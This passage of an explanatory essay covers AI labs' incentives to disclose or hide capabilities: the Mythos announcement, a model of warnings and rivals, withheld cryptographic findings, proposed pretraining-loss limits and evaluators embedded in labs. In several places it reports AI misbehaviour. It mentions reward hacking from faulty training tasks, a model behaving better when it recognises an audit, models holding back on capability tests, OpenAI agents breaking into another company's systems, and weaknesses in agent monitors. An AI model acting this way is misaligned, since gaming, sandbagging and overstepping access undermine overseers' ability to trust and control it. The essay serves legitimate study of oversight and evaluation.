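Two weeks later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the announcement fear-based marketing. Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026) quotes him comparing Anthropic to a company that has built a bomb and tells people "we will sell you a bomb shelter for $100 million". Anthropic was giving away $100 million in usage credits, though participants would have to pay once those ran out. Altman was also talking about a competitor, but he had a point, because a warning that a model is too dangerous to release is also a claim that the model is very good.

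Anthropic said it restricted access to give defenders a head start, because other developers would soon have similar models and some of them might not be careful. It also wanted better safeguards against dangerous outputs, and planned to try them first on a less risky model. In May, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that their main concern had been the model's ability to build complete attacks as well as find flaws. These reasons explain the restriction better than the publicity, since Anthropic could have briefed its partners privately. But thousands of organisations outside the partnership also needed to prepare, and a secret shared with more than 50 organisations would probably have leaked.

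Outsiders couldn't check most of the claims. *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, complained that Anthropic's 244-page technical report on the model contained no count of the flaws, and that the figure of "thousands" appeared only in the announcement and the accompanying blog post. Carlini and colleagues admitted this difficulty. Software makers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of the flaws, and under coordinated disclosure the details of the rest could not yet be published.

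As a partial remedy, Anthropic published hashes of some of the reports it was withholding. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a document. Nobody can work out the document from its hash, but anyone who later sees the document can repeat the calculation to confirm that it hasn't changed. Anthropic promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw it described. Until then, a hash showed only that Anthropic had written a document, which might have been wrong about the flaw.

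Contractors also reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them. Carlini and colleagues estimated that, if the rest were similar, there would be more than a thousand further critical flaws. That assumption is questionable, because Anthropic was sending the most serious-looking reports for human review.

OpenAI's later conduct is better evidence that the danger was real. In August it joined Anthropic and more than 100 other companies in warning that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that days later OpenAI said its own Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cyber capability and that only trusted testers would initially get its strongest cyber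 capabilities. Altman's company had adopted much the same policy he had mocked in April, but this doesn't refute his charge, because a true warning can still be good marketing.

### A model of warnings and rivals

Ding uses the Mythos announcement to ask why a lab would publish evidence of danger if that might make a rival work faster. In Ding's model, a lab tests its AI and may find proof of a dangerous capability. The lab also knows whether it has reached an advanced stage that a rival would find worth chasing. Advanced labs are more likely to find such proof, but the proof itself doesn't reveal the lab's stage.

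A lab with proof can publish a warning or stay silent, while a lab without proof can only stay silent. Defenders who see a warning take precautions. The rival sees whether the lab has published a warning, then either keeps to its research schedule or speeds up.

Publishing brings the lab a reward $b$. This includes its own benefit from a lower risk of accidents, plus anything else it gains, such as a subsidy. Preparing the warning costs $k$, which is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to $C$. If the rival speeds up, an advanced lab loses $K_H$ and a less advanced one loses the smaller amount $K_L$, because it has less of a lead to protect. Suppose the rival speeds up after a share $x$ of warnings. A lab whose loss is $K$ then publishes if

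$$k \le b - Kx,$$

so it publishes a share $(b - Kx)/C$ of its dangerous findings. This is a cut-off like Verrecchia's, except that part of the cost of disclosure now depends on what the rival infers from it. Since $K_H$ is larger than $K_L$, an advanced lab is more likely to stay silent about the same danger.

The rival gains more from speeding up if the other lab is advanced. But an accident could hurt the rival too, so it has less reason to speed up once it knows that the danger is real. Suppose speeding up is worth 10 to the rival if the other lab is advanced and nothing otherwise. The rival loses 3 by speeding up either way, plus another 2 in expected accident losses if it knows that the danger is real. After a warning, the rival therefore breaks even if it thinks there is a 50% chance that the other lab is advanced. Ding calls this break-even probability $u$, so here $u = 0.5$.

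In this example, advanced labs account for 60% of dangerous findings ($q = 0.6$). Advanced labs lose 2 from a speed-up, less advanced labs lose 1, and the maximum reporting cost is 10. The reward starts at 2.

If the rival never reacted to warnings, all labs would publish 20% of their dangerous findings. Advanced labs would then issue 60% of warnings, which is enough to make speeding up worthwhile for the rival. If the rival always reacted, advanced labs would publish nothing, and every warning would come from a less advanced lab that wasn't worth speeding up for. In the stable outcome, the rival speeds up after half of warnings, advanced labs publish 10% of their dangerous findings, and less advanced labs publish 15%. Out of 1,000 dangerous findings, advanced labs make 600 and publish 60, while less advanced labs make 400 and also publish 60. The rival therefore thinks there is a 50% chance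 that a warning comes from an advanced lab, and it has no reason to react more or less often.

If the reward rose to 3 and the rival still sped up after half of warnings, advanced labs would publish 20% of their findings and the other labs 25%, so about 55% of warnings would come from advanced labs. The rival would then want to speed up more often, which would discourage advanced labs in particular. In the new stable outcome, the rival speeds up after three quarters of warnings. Advanced labs publish 15% of their findings and the other labs 22.5%, so exactly half of warnings still come from advanced labs.

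With the reward, the share of dangerous findings that lead the rival to speed up would more than double, from 6% to 13.5%. But an official who studied only the published warnings would see 50% more of them, from the same mix of labs, and might conclude that the reward was working well.

In general, the rival's reaction rises in proportion to the reward until it reaches 100%, which happens at

$$b^\dagger = K_H + \frac{(1-q)\,u\,(K_H - K_L)}{q - u} = 2 + \frac{0.4 \times 0.5 \times 1}{0.1} = 4.$$

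This applies only if $q$ is greater than $u$. Otherwise a dangerous finding isn't a strong enough sign of progress to make the rival speed up, and advanced labs have no special reason to stay silent.

With a reward of 1 or less, another possible outcome in the example is that no lab ever issues a warning. Each lab stays silent because it expects its rival to treat any warning as a sign that the lab is advanced. Ding argues that this silence is fragile. A less advanced lab has less to fear from issuing a warning, so the rival ought to assume that an unexpected warning came from a less advanced lab.

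### When rewards make accidents more likely

Ding assumes in a numerical example that a warning lowers the chance of an accident by 3 percentage points, because defenders act on it, while a speed-up by the rival raises the chance by 4. If the rival speeds up after a share $x$ of warnings, each warning changes the risk by $4x - 3$ points on average. Warnings do more harm than good if $x$ is more than three quarters. The table combines these figures with the example above.

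| Reward to the lab | Dangerous findings published | Warnings that lead to a speed-up | Change in accident risk per warning | Change per dangerous finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 4.5% | 19% | −2.25 points | −0.10 points |
| 1.5 | 9% | 37.5% | −1.5 points | −0.14 points |
| 2 | 12% | 50% | −1 point | −0.12 points |
| 3 | 18% | 75% | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 24% | 100% | +1 point | +0.24 points |

The top row shows a lab with no outside reward. If the lab would lose 25 in an accident, a 3-point reduction in risk is worth 0.75 to it. Adding a subsidy of 0.75 gives the best result, because the benefit of the extra warnings outweighs the harm from the extra haste. A larger subsidy brings out more warnings but makes each one less useful, and at a reward above 3 the public would be safer if labs couldn't issue warnings. Ding also shows that if the lab itself has enough to lose from an accident, even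 a small subsidy increases the risk.

In the model, voluntary warnings always reduce risk when labs get no outside reward for them. Warning has a downside, so a lab whose only gain from it is protection from accidents won't warn if it expects the rival's reaction to cancel out that protection. The lab's willingness to warn is therefore evidence that warning helps.

This makes Altman's accusation matter more, since publicity is an outside reward. If Anthropic expected the Mythos announcement to bring in customers or investors, its decision to go public is much weaker evidence that the announcement made anybody safer. The same problem arises if a warning mainly protects the lab's own users while the rival's haste endangers other people.

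### Warning defenders in private

A lab might instead warn defenders confidentially, so that the rival learns nothing. Suppose a private warning reaches fewer defenders and lowers the risk by 2.2 points instead of 3. If the total reward for going public is 2, including a subsidy that also applies to private warnings, a private warning is worth 1.8 to the lab.

An advanced lab then gives up 0.2 by going private, but avoids losing 2 if the rival reacts. It is indifferent between the two channels if the rival reacts to 10% of public warnings. If the rival reacted more often than that, every advanced lab would go private, and the rival would have no reason to react to the remaining public warnings. So the private channel cuts the share of public warnings the rival reacts to from 50% to 10%.

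Less advanced labs still warn publicly, now for 19% of their dangerous findings. Advanced labs report 18% of theirs and make about 70% of those reports publicly. With the private option available, the accident risk per dangerous finding falls by 0.47 points, compared with 0.12 when labs could only warn publicly, even though labs don't use the private option very often. It also makes subsidies safer. If public and private reports earn the same subsidy, raising it doesn't widen the gap of 0.2 between them, so the rival doesn't react more often.

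A private channel has to be reasonably effective to do this. In the example, if a private warning were worth less than 1 to the lab, nobody would use it, and the rival would still react to half of the public warnings.

### What the model leaves out

Some of these results depend more on the model's assumptions than others. Advanced labs stay silent more often because they have more to lose if the rival speeds up. If an advanced lab were too far ahead to catch, news of its lead would discourage the rival, and advanced labs would be more willing to speak. The rival's belief stays at exactly 50% because the model has a single rival with a single break-even point. Ding shows that if rivals' costs vary, a larger reward raises the belief slightly, though by less than it would if rivals didn't react. The benefit of the private channel depends on it staying private.

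Ding's lab also reveals only proof of the danger, whereas Anthropic published Mythos Preview's scores in a 244-page report. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that Anthropic had never before issued such a report without also making the model commercially available. OpenAI could read about the company's progress in Anthropic's report instead of having to infer it from the warning.

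The paper doesn't show that the warning changed any rival's schedule. A week after the announcement, OpenAI expanded a programme that gives trusted security workers access to its models, but that programme had been running since February, and giving defenders more access isn't the same as speeding up research. Ding's best evidence that labs respond to news of each other's progress is OpenAI's account of its work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids. OpenAI began a targeted effort within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. But Ding's rival hesitates because a danger has been confirmed, and a rumour of a mathematical proof doesn't confirm any danger.

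### The December statement on cryptography

In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI warned the public about a different danger and revealed much less. In July, Anthropic had openly published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), which describes attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and on a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, but the later discoveries concerned systems that were in use.

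The government made the first announcement on 2 December, when three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), the US codebreaking and eavesdropping agency, said that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some current cryptography. They saw no immediate and widespread threat. But the NSA also published its own notice that day, describing the discoveries as a "significant threat" to the systems that keep sensitive information secret, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). Both descriptions could be right, since a threat can be serious without being immediate, but a bank manager deciding what to do that week would have found it hard to act on both.

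Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December. Researchers at the two labs had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The labs said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and didn't affect the government's new post-quantum standards, which aim to resist future quantum computers. They urged everyone to switch to those standards and said they would finish switching their own systems in the first half of 2027, instead of several years later.

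They did not name the affected algorithms and said they would not publish their methods or exact discovery dates. They had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

Coordinated disclosure works less well for a weakness like this than for a bug in a browser. A company can fix its own browser and send users the update, but no single organisation can update the whole internet's cryptography. The details will remain dangerous as long as many organisations use the old methods. Defenders don't need the details to switch to new methods, so the labs could withhold a lot without making the warning useless.

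The statement still helps attackers a little. Anyone who knows that two labs have succeeded has more reason to search, and can skip the standards that the labs have ruled out. Rival labs probably learned less from the statement than from the Mythos announcement. Because Anthropic and OpenAI made the statement together and withheld the dates, readers couldn't tell which of them was ahead.

Bitcoin uses elliptic-curve mathematics to prove that an owner has authorised a payment. The labs didn't say whether the weaknesses affected that mathematics, and investors wanted to know. Bitcoin's price fell sharply after the government's announcement. The Rupture Brief reports that it rose from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700 after the joint statement and had lost the gain by mid-afternoon. Anyone at the labs or in the government who knew the answer could have made a lot of money by trading on it, though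 no evidence has emerged that anybody did.

Before December, outsiders had struggled to interpret the labs' silence, which was weak evidence because a lab with nothing to report would also have been silent. On 28 November, *Cryptography in the Age of AI* (Cook, 2026) discussed speculation that AI labs were withholding cryptographic results too dangerous to publish, and gave a reason to doubt it. A week later, it was clear that the labs had been withholding such results.

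### The request to pause

VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been telling officials since the summer about unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics relevant to breaking encryption. The labs had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The government asked them to pause.

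The NSA wanted any further research confined to a small team that coordinated closely with it, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Geo News, 2026), a Reuters story, cites two unnamed sources who said that all three companies had complied. One source said that Anthropic's work had been on hold since October and that Google's had almost stopped in November. VandeHei found it unclear whether every lab had paused. The joint statement mentions neither a request nor a pause.

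One reason to pause the research is that spies can't steal a discovery nobody has made. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials feared China could take the labs' work and use it to break encryption. If theft is the most likely way for an adversary to learn of a weakness, stopping the research protects people even if it also delays the discovery of other weaknesses.

*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that governments and labs should distinguish caution about publishing discoveries from slowing the research. Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, supports private coordination when defenders need time to respond. But cryptographers trust a system because many people have tried to break it and failed. If American labs stop trying, adversaries may find the weaknesses first, and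 defenders will get no warning. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, as her article discloses. Anthropic and OpenAI cited her argument in their statement, which suggests that they weren't entirely happy with the restrictions.

Two labs found weaknesses separately, which supports her view that others could too. Reuters' sources mention estimates that Chinese models are about 90 days behind American ones, and say that the pause has already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months. Even the labs' own systems may not be fully protected until June 2027, almost seven months after the statement, and most organisations will presumably take longer. A 90-day lead can't cover that period. Tighter security around the findings would address the fear of theft without giving up the lead, if the labs can keep determined spies out.

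Reuters reports that the NSA is considering going further by requiring security clearances for sensitive cryptographic work in the AI industry and a first look at significant findings. Altman said on a podcast that the government was right to take charge of such decisions. Christopher Soghoian, an independent cybersecurity expert, predicted that the effort would fail because foreign companies would do the research themselves.

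Giving the NSA a first look would also differ from the private channel in Ding's model, where the people who receive a warning only protect themselves. The NSA can use a weakness to spy on others, and it can ask the lab that reported it to stop work. Labs that expect such a request have a reason to report later or to avoid looking for weaknesses. The government could reduce that risk by having a separate defensive agency receive the reports and by setting a time limit on any resulting pause.

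## Pretraining loss as a proposed limit on AI development

The NSA's request covered one line of research, but on 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed limits on AI development in general. He based them partly on *pretraining loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after its first stage of training. Lower is better. Labs had hardly ever published this number, and until then it had mattered mainly to researchers, who use it to forecast how good a model will be. Under Pachocki's proposal, a lab whose loss fell far enough would have to hold back until it had better ways to monitor its models.

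### How to calculate loss

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and learns to predict the next one. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model "I really like", looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate", and takes minus the natural logarithm. Loss is the average over all $n$ tokens that the model has to predict:

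$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_i.$$

Suppose a model gives "like" a probability of 50% and "chocolate" 25%. Its losses on the two tokens are 0.69 and 1.39, which average 1.04. A better model that gives "like" the same 50% but "chocolate" 40% has an average loss of 0.80. Perplexity is the average loss $L$ on another scale, $e^L$, and is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between. These two models have perplexities of about 2.8 and 2.2.

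### What OpenAI published

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, gave the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of the company's own code that it had kept out of training. GPT-4o had a loss of 0.904, GPT-6.2 Astra 0.761, and an unreleased model from November 0.732, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The typical probability given to the correct next token therefore rose from about 40% for GPT-4o to 48% for the unreleased model. Small differences compound over a long text, so a model with a loss of 0.761 gives a 100-token passage about 1.6 million times the probability that a model with a loss of 0.904 does.

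Pachocki expected further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70, though he didn't know what they would be. He also expected such models to be harder to check for bad behaviour, so he suggested that labs agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and commit not to cross it until they reached a concrete milestone. His example was a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which look for signs of trouble in a model's written reasoning.

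The limit might be close. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the data for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. They found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. At the faster rate, OpenAI would get from 0.732 to the window of 0.68 to 0.70 in two and a half to four months. At the old rate, it would take about a year and a half to reach 0.70.

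The size of the acceleration is uncertain because the faster trend covers less than a year. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports four to ten times, depending on how METR fits the line. Two indices that combine many capability tests show no matching jump. METR's tentative explanation is that models also differ in how well they use long outputs, such as extended reasoning, which can improve test results without much change in loss. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suspected that the curve's shape was partly an artefact, since recent models train more on code and OpenAI measured loss on code.

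### Why a lab would reveal its progress

OpenAI had a reason to keep the curve secret. Pachocki wrote that "it gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand", but thought the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed that. Anthropic acted on a similar concern in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), redacting most of the evidence that METR had found most informative because, it said, the evidence could speed up other developers. OpenAI may also have gained from revealing the curve, because a steepening curve is good news for investors.

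After OpenAI published, its rivals were in a more awkward position if they stayed silent. On 30 November, Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) called on Anthropic to publish its own losses, and to explain its reasoning if it thought loss was a poor measure. Four days later Anthropic did both. This looks a little like unravelling, although Anthropic also had an argument to make that the data supported.

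Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He said he was "responding in kind" and gave loss figures going back to Claude 1. Loss had stayed at 0.279 for three successive versions of Claude Sonnet, from mid-2024 to early 2025. It then fell to 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026, 0.237 for Fable 5.2, and 0.225 for an unreleased model in November. Rivals could see from this that Anthropic, like OpenAI, had a much stronger model than any it was selling.

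### What a limit on loss would miss

Kaplan agreed with Pachocki that labs needed shared measures and called loss an excellent research tool. His main objection to using it as a limit was that it doesn't reflect the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks such as coding problems and the training process reinforces successful attempts. He illustrated this with OpenAI's models. The capability scores below, as 机器之心 reports them, come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number.

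| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was considerably more capable. The three Claude Sonnet models with the same loss of 0.279 scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5.

This is a strong argument against a limit based on loss alone, but Pachocki had proposed using other measurements too. A limit on loss could still slow progress, and Ivanov estimated by how much in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, using 19 reasoning models that anyone can download. Among models with the same loss, capability scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall. If the same pattern held at the leading labs, a cap on loss would at most halve the speed of progress.

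That estimate describes a period when labs were free to improve both stages of training. Under a cap on pretraining loss, they would move people and computers to reinforcement learning, so progress might slow by less than half. Kaplan thought they would take smaller, cheaper pretrained models and train them much more in the second stage. They might also move some ordinary text prediction into that stage, where the limit wouldn't apply.

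Kaplan argued that this could be more dangerous than continuing to improve pretraining. Anthropic trains its models on thousands of reinforcement-learning tasks, and a badly designed reward in one task can teach a model to maximise its score instead of doing what its developers want. Anthropic has linked some recent misbehaviour to faulty tasks. He also compared four Claude models that went through the same second stage of training. In an automated audit, scores for misaligned behaviour fell from 3.19 for the smallest model to 2.67 for the largest, which suggests that stronger pretraining makes models easier to align.

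Four models from one company are weak evidence, as Kaplan acknowledged. The largest model also showed the most awareness of being tested, so it may have behaved better only because it recognised the audit. Kaplan also conceded part of Pachocki's worry, that models with lower loss can do more without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. Still, his argument shows that a limit on one stage of training needs to be accompanied by some restraint on the other stage.

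A limit can also let a lot of unused progress build up. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that labs could find better training methods while they wait, then use them all at once when the limit rises.

### Comparing one lab with another

Labs divide text into tokens differently, which affects loss because loss is an average per token. According to *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, GPT-3 used about 50,000 distinct tokens and GPT-4 about 100,000. David Manheim pointed out the problem on the day of Pachocki's proposal, in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026). He wrote that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so its models would look closer to any fixed limit.

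Suppose two labs' models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 200. The first lab splits the passage into 250 tokens, so its loss is 200/250 = 0.80 per token. The second splits it into 320 tokens, so its loss is 200/320 = 0.625 per token. If labs had to stop when their loss per token fell below 0.70, the second lab would have to stop while the first could continue, although neither model is better. The first lab could move further from the limit by using longer tokens. If it split the passage into 200 tokens, its loss would be 1.00 per token.

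Three OpenAI employees quickly replied that Pachocki hadn't made a specific proposal and that adjusting for tokens wasn't hard. They were right that the adjustment is easy. If the passage has 1,000 characters, both models have a loss of 0.20 per character however the labs divide it into tokens. Ivanov made this adjustment in the study of open models. Manheim's complaint was partly about manners, since people who want a common rule shouldn't leave their competitors to explain why it needs adjusting to be fair.

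A bigger obstacle is that the companies used different texts. OpenAI measured loss on its own code, and Anthropic used its own data and units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). Claude 1 had a loss of 0.313 in March 2023. If the two companies' numbers were directly comparable, Claude 1 would have passed OpenAI's window of 0.68 to 0.70 more than three years before OpenAI got near it.

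A common limit would therefore require measuring every lab's loss on the same text, which the labs would have to keep out of training. They would have a good reason to do so, unlike with a benchmark, because training on the text would lower a lab's loss and bring it closer to having to stop. But a lab might remove too much. If it knew that the text was mostly Python code, it could leave most Python out of pretraining and teach it in the second stage, after the loss had been measured.

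### Making a model look worse

Zach Stein-Perlman, who commented on Manheim's post, called perplexity "very Goodhartable", after Goodhart's law. He said a lab could surely increase it while barely harming the abilities it cared about. Manheim replied that loss was harder to game than most plausible measures, though he agreed that a lab could easily raise it by sabotaging its results on a particular dataset. They may have been thinking of different directions, since a lab can raise its model's loss whenever it likes but can't lower it on text the model has never seen without making the model better at predicting.

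For example, a lab could make a finished model reserve 5% of its probability for a token that never appears in real text. Every real token then gets 95% of its previous probability, and the loss rises by $-\ln 0.95$, or about 0.05. A model with a true loss of 0.69 would show a loss of 0.74. Users would notice no difference, because simple software could ignore the extra token and recover the original probabilities. At OpenAI's recent pace, 0.05 corresponds to about four months of progress.

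An inspector with access to the probabilities would spot that trick at once. Kaplan's examples are harder to police because labs might have honest reasons for them. A lab can change how it adjusts the model towards the end of pretraining, add a second training objective, or let the format of the test text drift from that of the training text. Each can make the loss look worse without making the final product worse. The lab loses almost nothing by doing this because customers don't buy a model for its pretraining loss.

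Kaplan thinks a broad capability index is safer, because a lab that wants a lower score must either sell a worse product or lie, and auditors are more likely to catch a lie. This is a good argument if the lab tests the same model it sells, with the same settings. But the strongest models at both companies are unreleased, and an unreleased model can score badly without losing customers. Settings matter too, and in Anthropic's own comparison, Claude models ran with their best internal settings while OpenAI's ran with publicly available ones.

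Kaplan eventually proposed keeping loss as an early warning and also tracking the finished model's capabilities, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. A lab would then have to distort several measures at once to hide its progress. Stein-Perlman preferred limiting computing power or requiring delays before labs deploy new models, and thought capping the ability of individual models was a fundamentally bad approach.

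### Capability thresholds and low scores

Although benchmarks give labs a reason to look capable, a limit on development gives them a reason to look less capable. *Capability thresholds*, levels of measured AI ability at which a lab or regulator requires extra safeguards or a halt, create the same incentive to look less capable. Labs write these thresholds into their safety policies and usually do much of the testing themselves. When a lab uses one test for both advertising and safety, as OpenAI did with SWE-bench Verified, a high score can help sell the model but make its release harder to approve.

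A lab can get a low score without falsifying anything. Suppose its policy requires extra safeguards once a model can complete half of a set of hacking tasks. If the model has a 20% chance of completing each task per attempt, it will score about 20% with one attempt and about 89% with ten. A real attacker would make the ten attempts. A lab in a hurry might make one, report the result accurately and release the model. It could also report the lowest of several plausible results, the reverse of publishing the best benchmark score from 27 variants.

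Outsiders will find it hard to catch this, because ability is easier to prove than inability. Grossman's seller can prove that he has at least six apples by showing them, but to prove that he has no more than six, he would have to let the buyer search the shop. Similarly, a lab can show that its model can break into a computer by having it do so in a test, but a failed attempt may only mean that the lab didn't try very hard. So if outsiders assume the worst about a silent lab, it can't prove them wrong just by publishing a low score.

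The model, as well as the lab, may hold back. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (Tian, 2026) analyses in general terms how a system's performance on a test can change when the test is used to decide its future permissions.

Lawmakers have partly avoided these problems by using computing power as a rough measure of ability. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set the threshold at $10^{26}$ calculations in training. But Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had used less than that, many of them much less, according to 机器之心. Some of these models led the field. Kaplan added that training methods are improving so fast that a lab might be able to stay at the frontier without exceeding $10^{26}$ in one training run. Since June, Anthropic has called for a lower threshold of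 $10^{25}$, which would cover more of its own models. That makes its disclosure more believable, though the lower threshold would also cover more of its competitors' models.

Labs don't always try to stay below a threshold. OpenAI itself gave Astra the "critical" cyber rating, and a frightening result can help win customers, which Altman complained about in the case of Mythos Preview. That commercial benefit partly offsets the incentive to score low on hacking tests. The benefit is much smaller for a capability like helping to make a biological weapon, since hardly any legitimate customer wants that. In that case, the reasons to test properly are mostly the lab's fear of causing a disaster and its employees' desire to know the answer.

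## What labs, evaluators and question writers owe once a stake exists

A lab may want to hide a low score from its customers or a high score from its regulator. Either way, the lab knows the result first, so a rule against hiding it achieves little unless someone else can check compliance. The rule also has to change what the lab gains by staying silent, and it should do less harm than the secrecy it prevents. Few such duties are law so far. Labs have promised to accept some, and the rest are proposals.

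### What labs should publish with a score

Labs should say how many attempts they made to get a published score. Readers who know that a lab picked the best of 27 variants on Chatbot Arena can roughly allow for the luck, so most of the reward for picking the best one disappears. It would be enough to report how many versions the lab had scored before it chose one, along with the tools, the computing budget and the number of tries per task, without listing every test on every half-trained model.

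These details also help readers interpret suspiciously low scores. If they know the lab allowed only one try at each hacking task, they can see that a failure is weak evidence that the model can't do the task. Arena could confirm a lab's count from its own records. If the lab ran the test itself, only its employees or an evaluator with access to its logs could confirm the count. The duty requires some bookkeeping, and rivals learn little from a count.

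A lab should also disclose whether it paid for a test, owns the questions or can read them. Disclosing any of these ties makes a record score on the test less impressive, so the lab has a reason to resist. But the disclosure takes almost no effort, and the test's owner can check it.

The third duty is to promise, before anyone knows the result, to publish it. Suppose a lab is equally likely to score 50 or 70, and readers who hear nothing assume 60 because they don't know that it ran the test. If the lab publishes only good results, it gets credit for 65 on average. If it has promised to publish everything, it gets credit for 60, its true average.

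The lab could make the promise checkable by filing a plan with an outside registry, as medical researchers do with trials. The plan would name the test, the model version, the conditions and the publication date. If the plan would reveal too much to rivals, the registry could keep it sealed until that date. A lab could then file ten plans and open only the one that went well, so the registry would have to publish how many each lab had filed. The lab would sometimes have to publish an embarrassing score. If results are too dangerous to publish, the plan should say who will receive them instead.

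### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers part of this. As enacted, it requires developers to publish a transparency report when they deploy a new frontier model. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators took part. They may redact trade secrets and security details, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as they safely can and keep the unredacted versions for five years.

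SB 53 also protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or a breach of the law, to the authorities or to managers who can act on it. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous way to report internally. These rules don't cover ordinary benchmarks, so SB 53 wouldn't require a lab to disclose that its chatbot score was the best of 27, and it probably wouldn't protect an engineer who revealed it.

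Signing the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI is one way for a company to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. Signatories report on their riskiest models to the EU's AI Office, and have to publish summaries only as far as that helps to assess or reduce systemic risks. Under the code, one sign of a healthy "risk culture" is that a company does not retaliate against workers who take concerns about these risks to the authorities. This is weaker than California's ban on retaliation, although the EU's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

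*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) points out that the code also requires signatories to have qualified outsiders evaluate their models, and that Illinois' SB 315 requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance with that law. Neither rule requires a lab to let outsiders work in its offices, which labs have so far done voluntarily.

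### Evaluators inside the labs

Outside evaluators used to test models mostly through the same kind of remote connection that customers use. In March 2026, an employee of METR, the nonprofit evaluator, spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. That summer, METR and the research group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Charnock and colleagues note that they couldn't query the model involved or inspect the infrastructure data directly.

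In September the heads of both labs promised evaluators employee-like access. Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). In October it announced that a METR team had started work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR employees have company equipment and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors.

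OpenAI followed on 16 November with four organisations, which its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* calls pilot embedded assessors. Apollo Research will look for signs that models covertly work against their developers. METR will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and Transluce will review the company's own alignment tests. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work.

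The agreements differ most in what the lab can stop from being published. The terms for METR come from EconoTimes and Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026). Mowshowitz quotes Apollo's terms, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) gives the size and length of its project. Transluce gives its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

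| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks |
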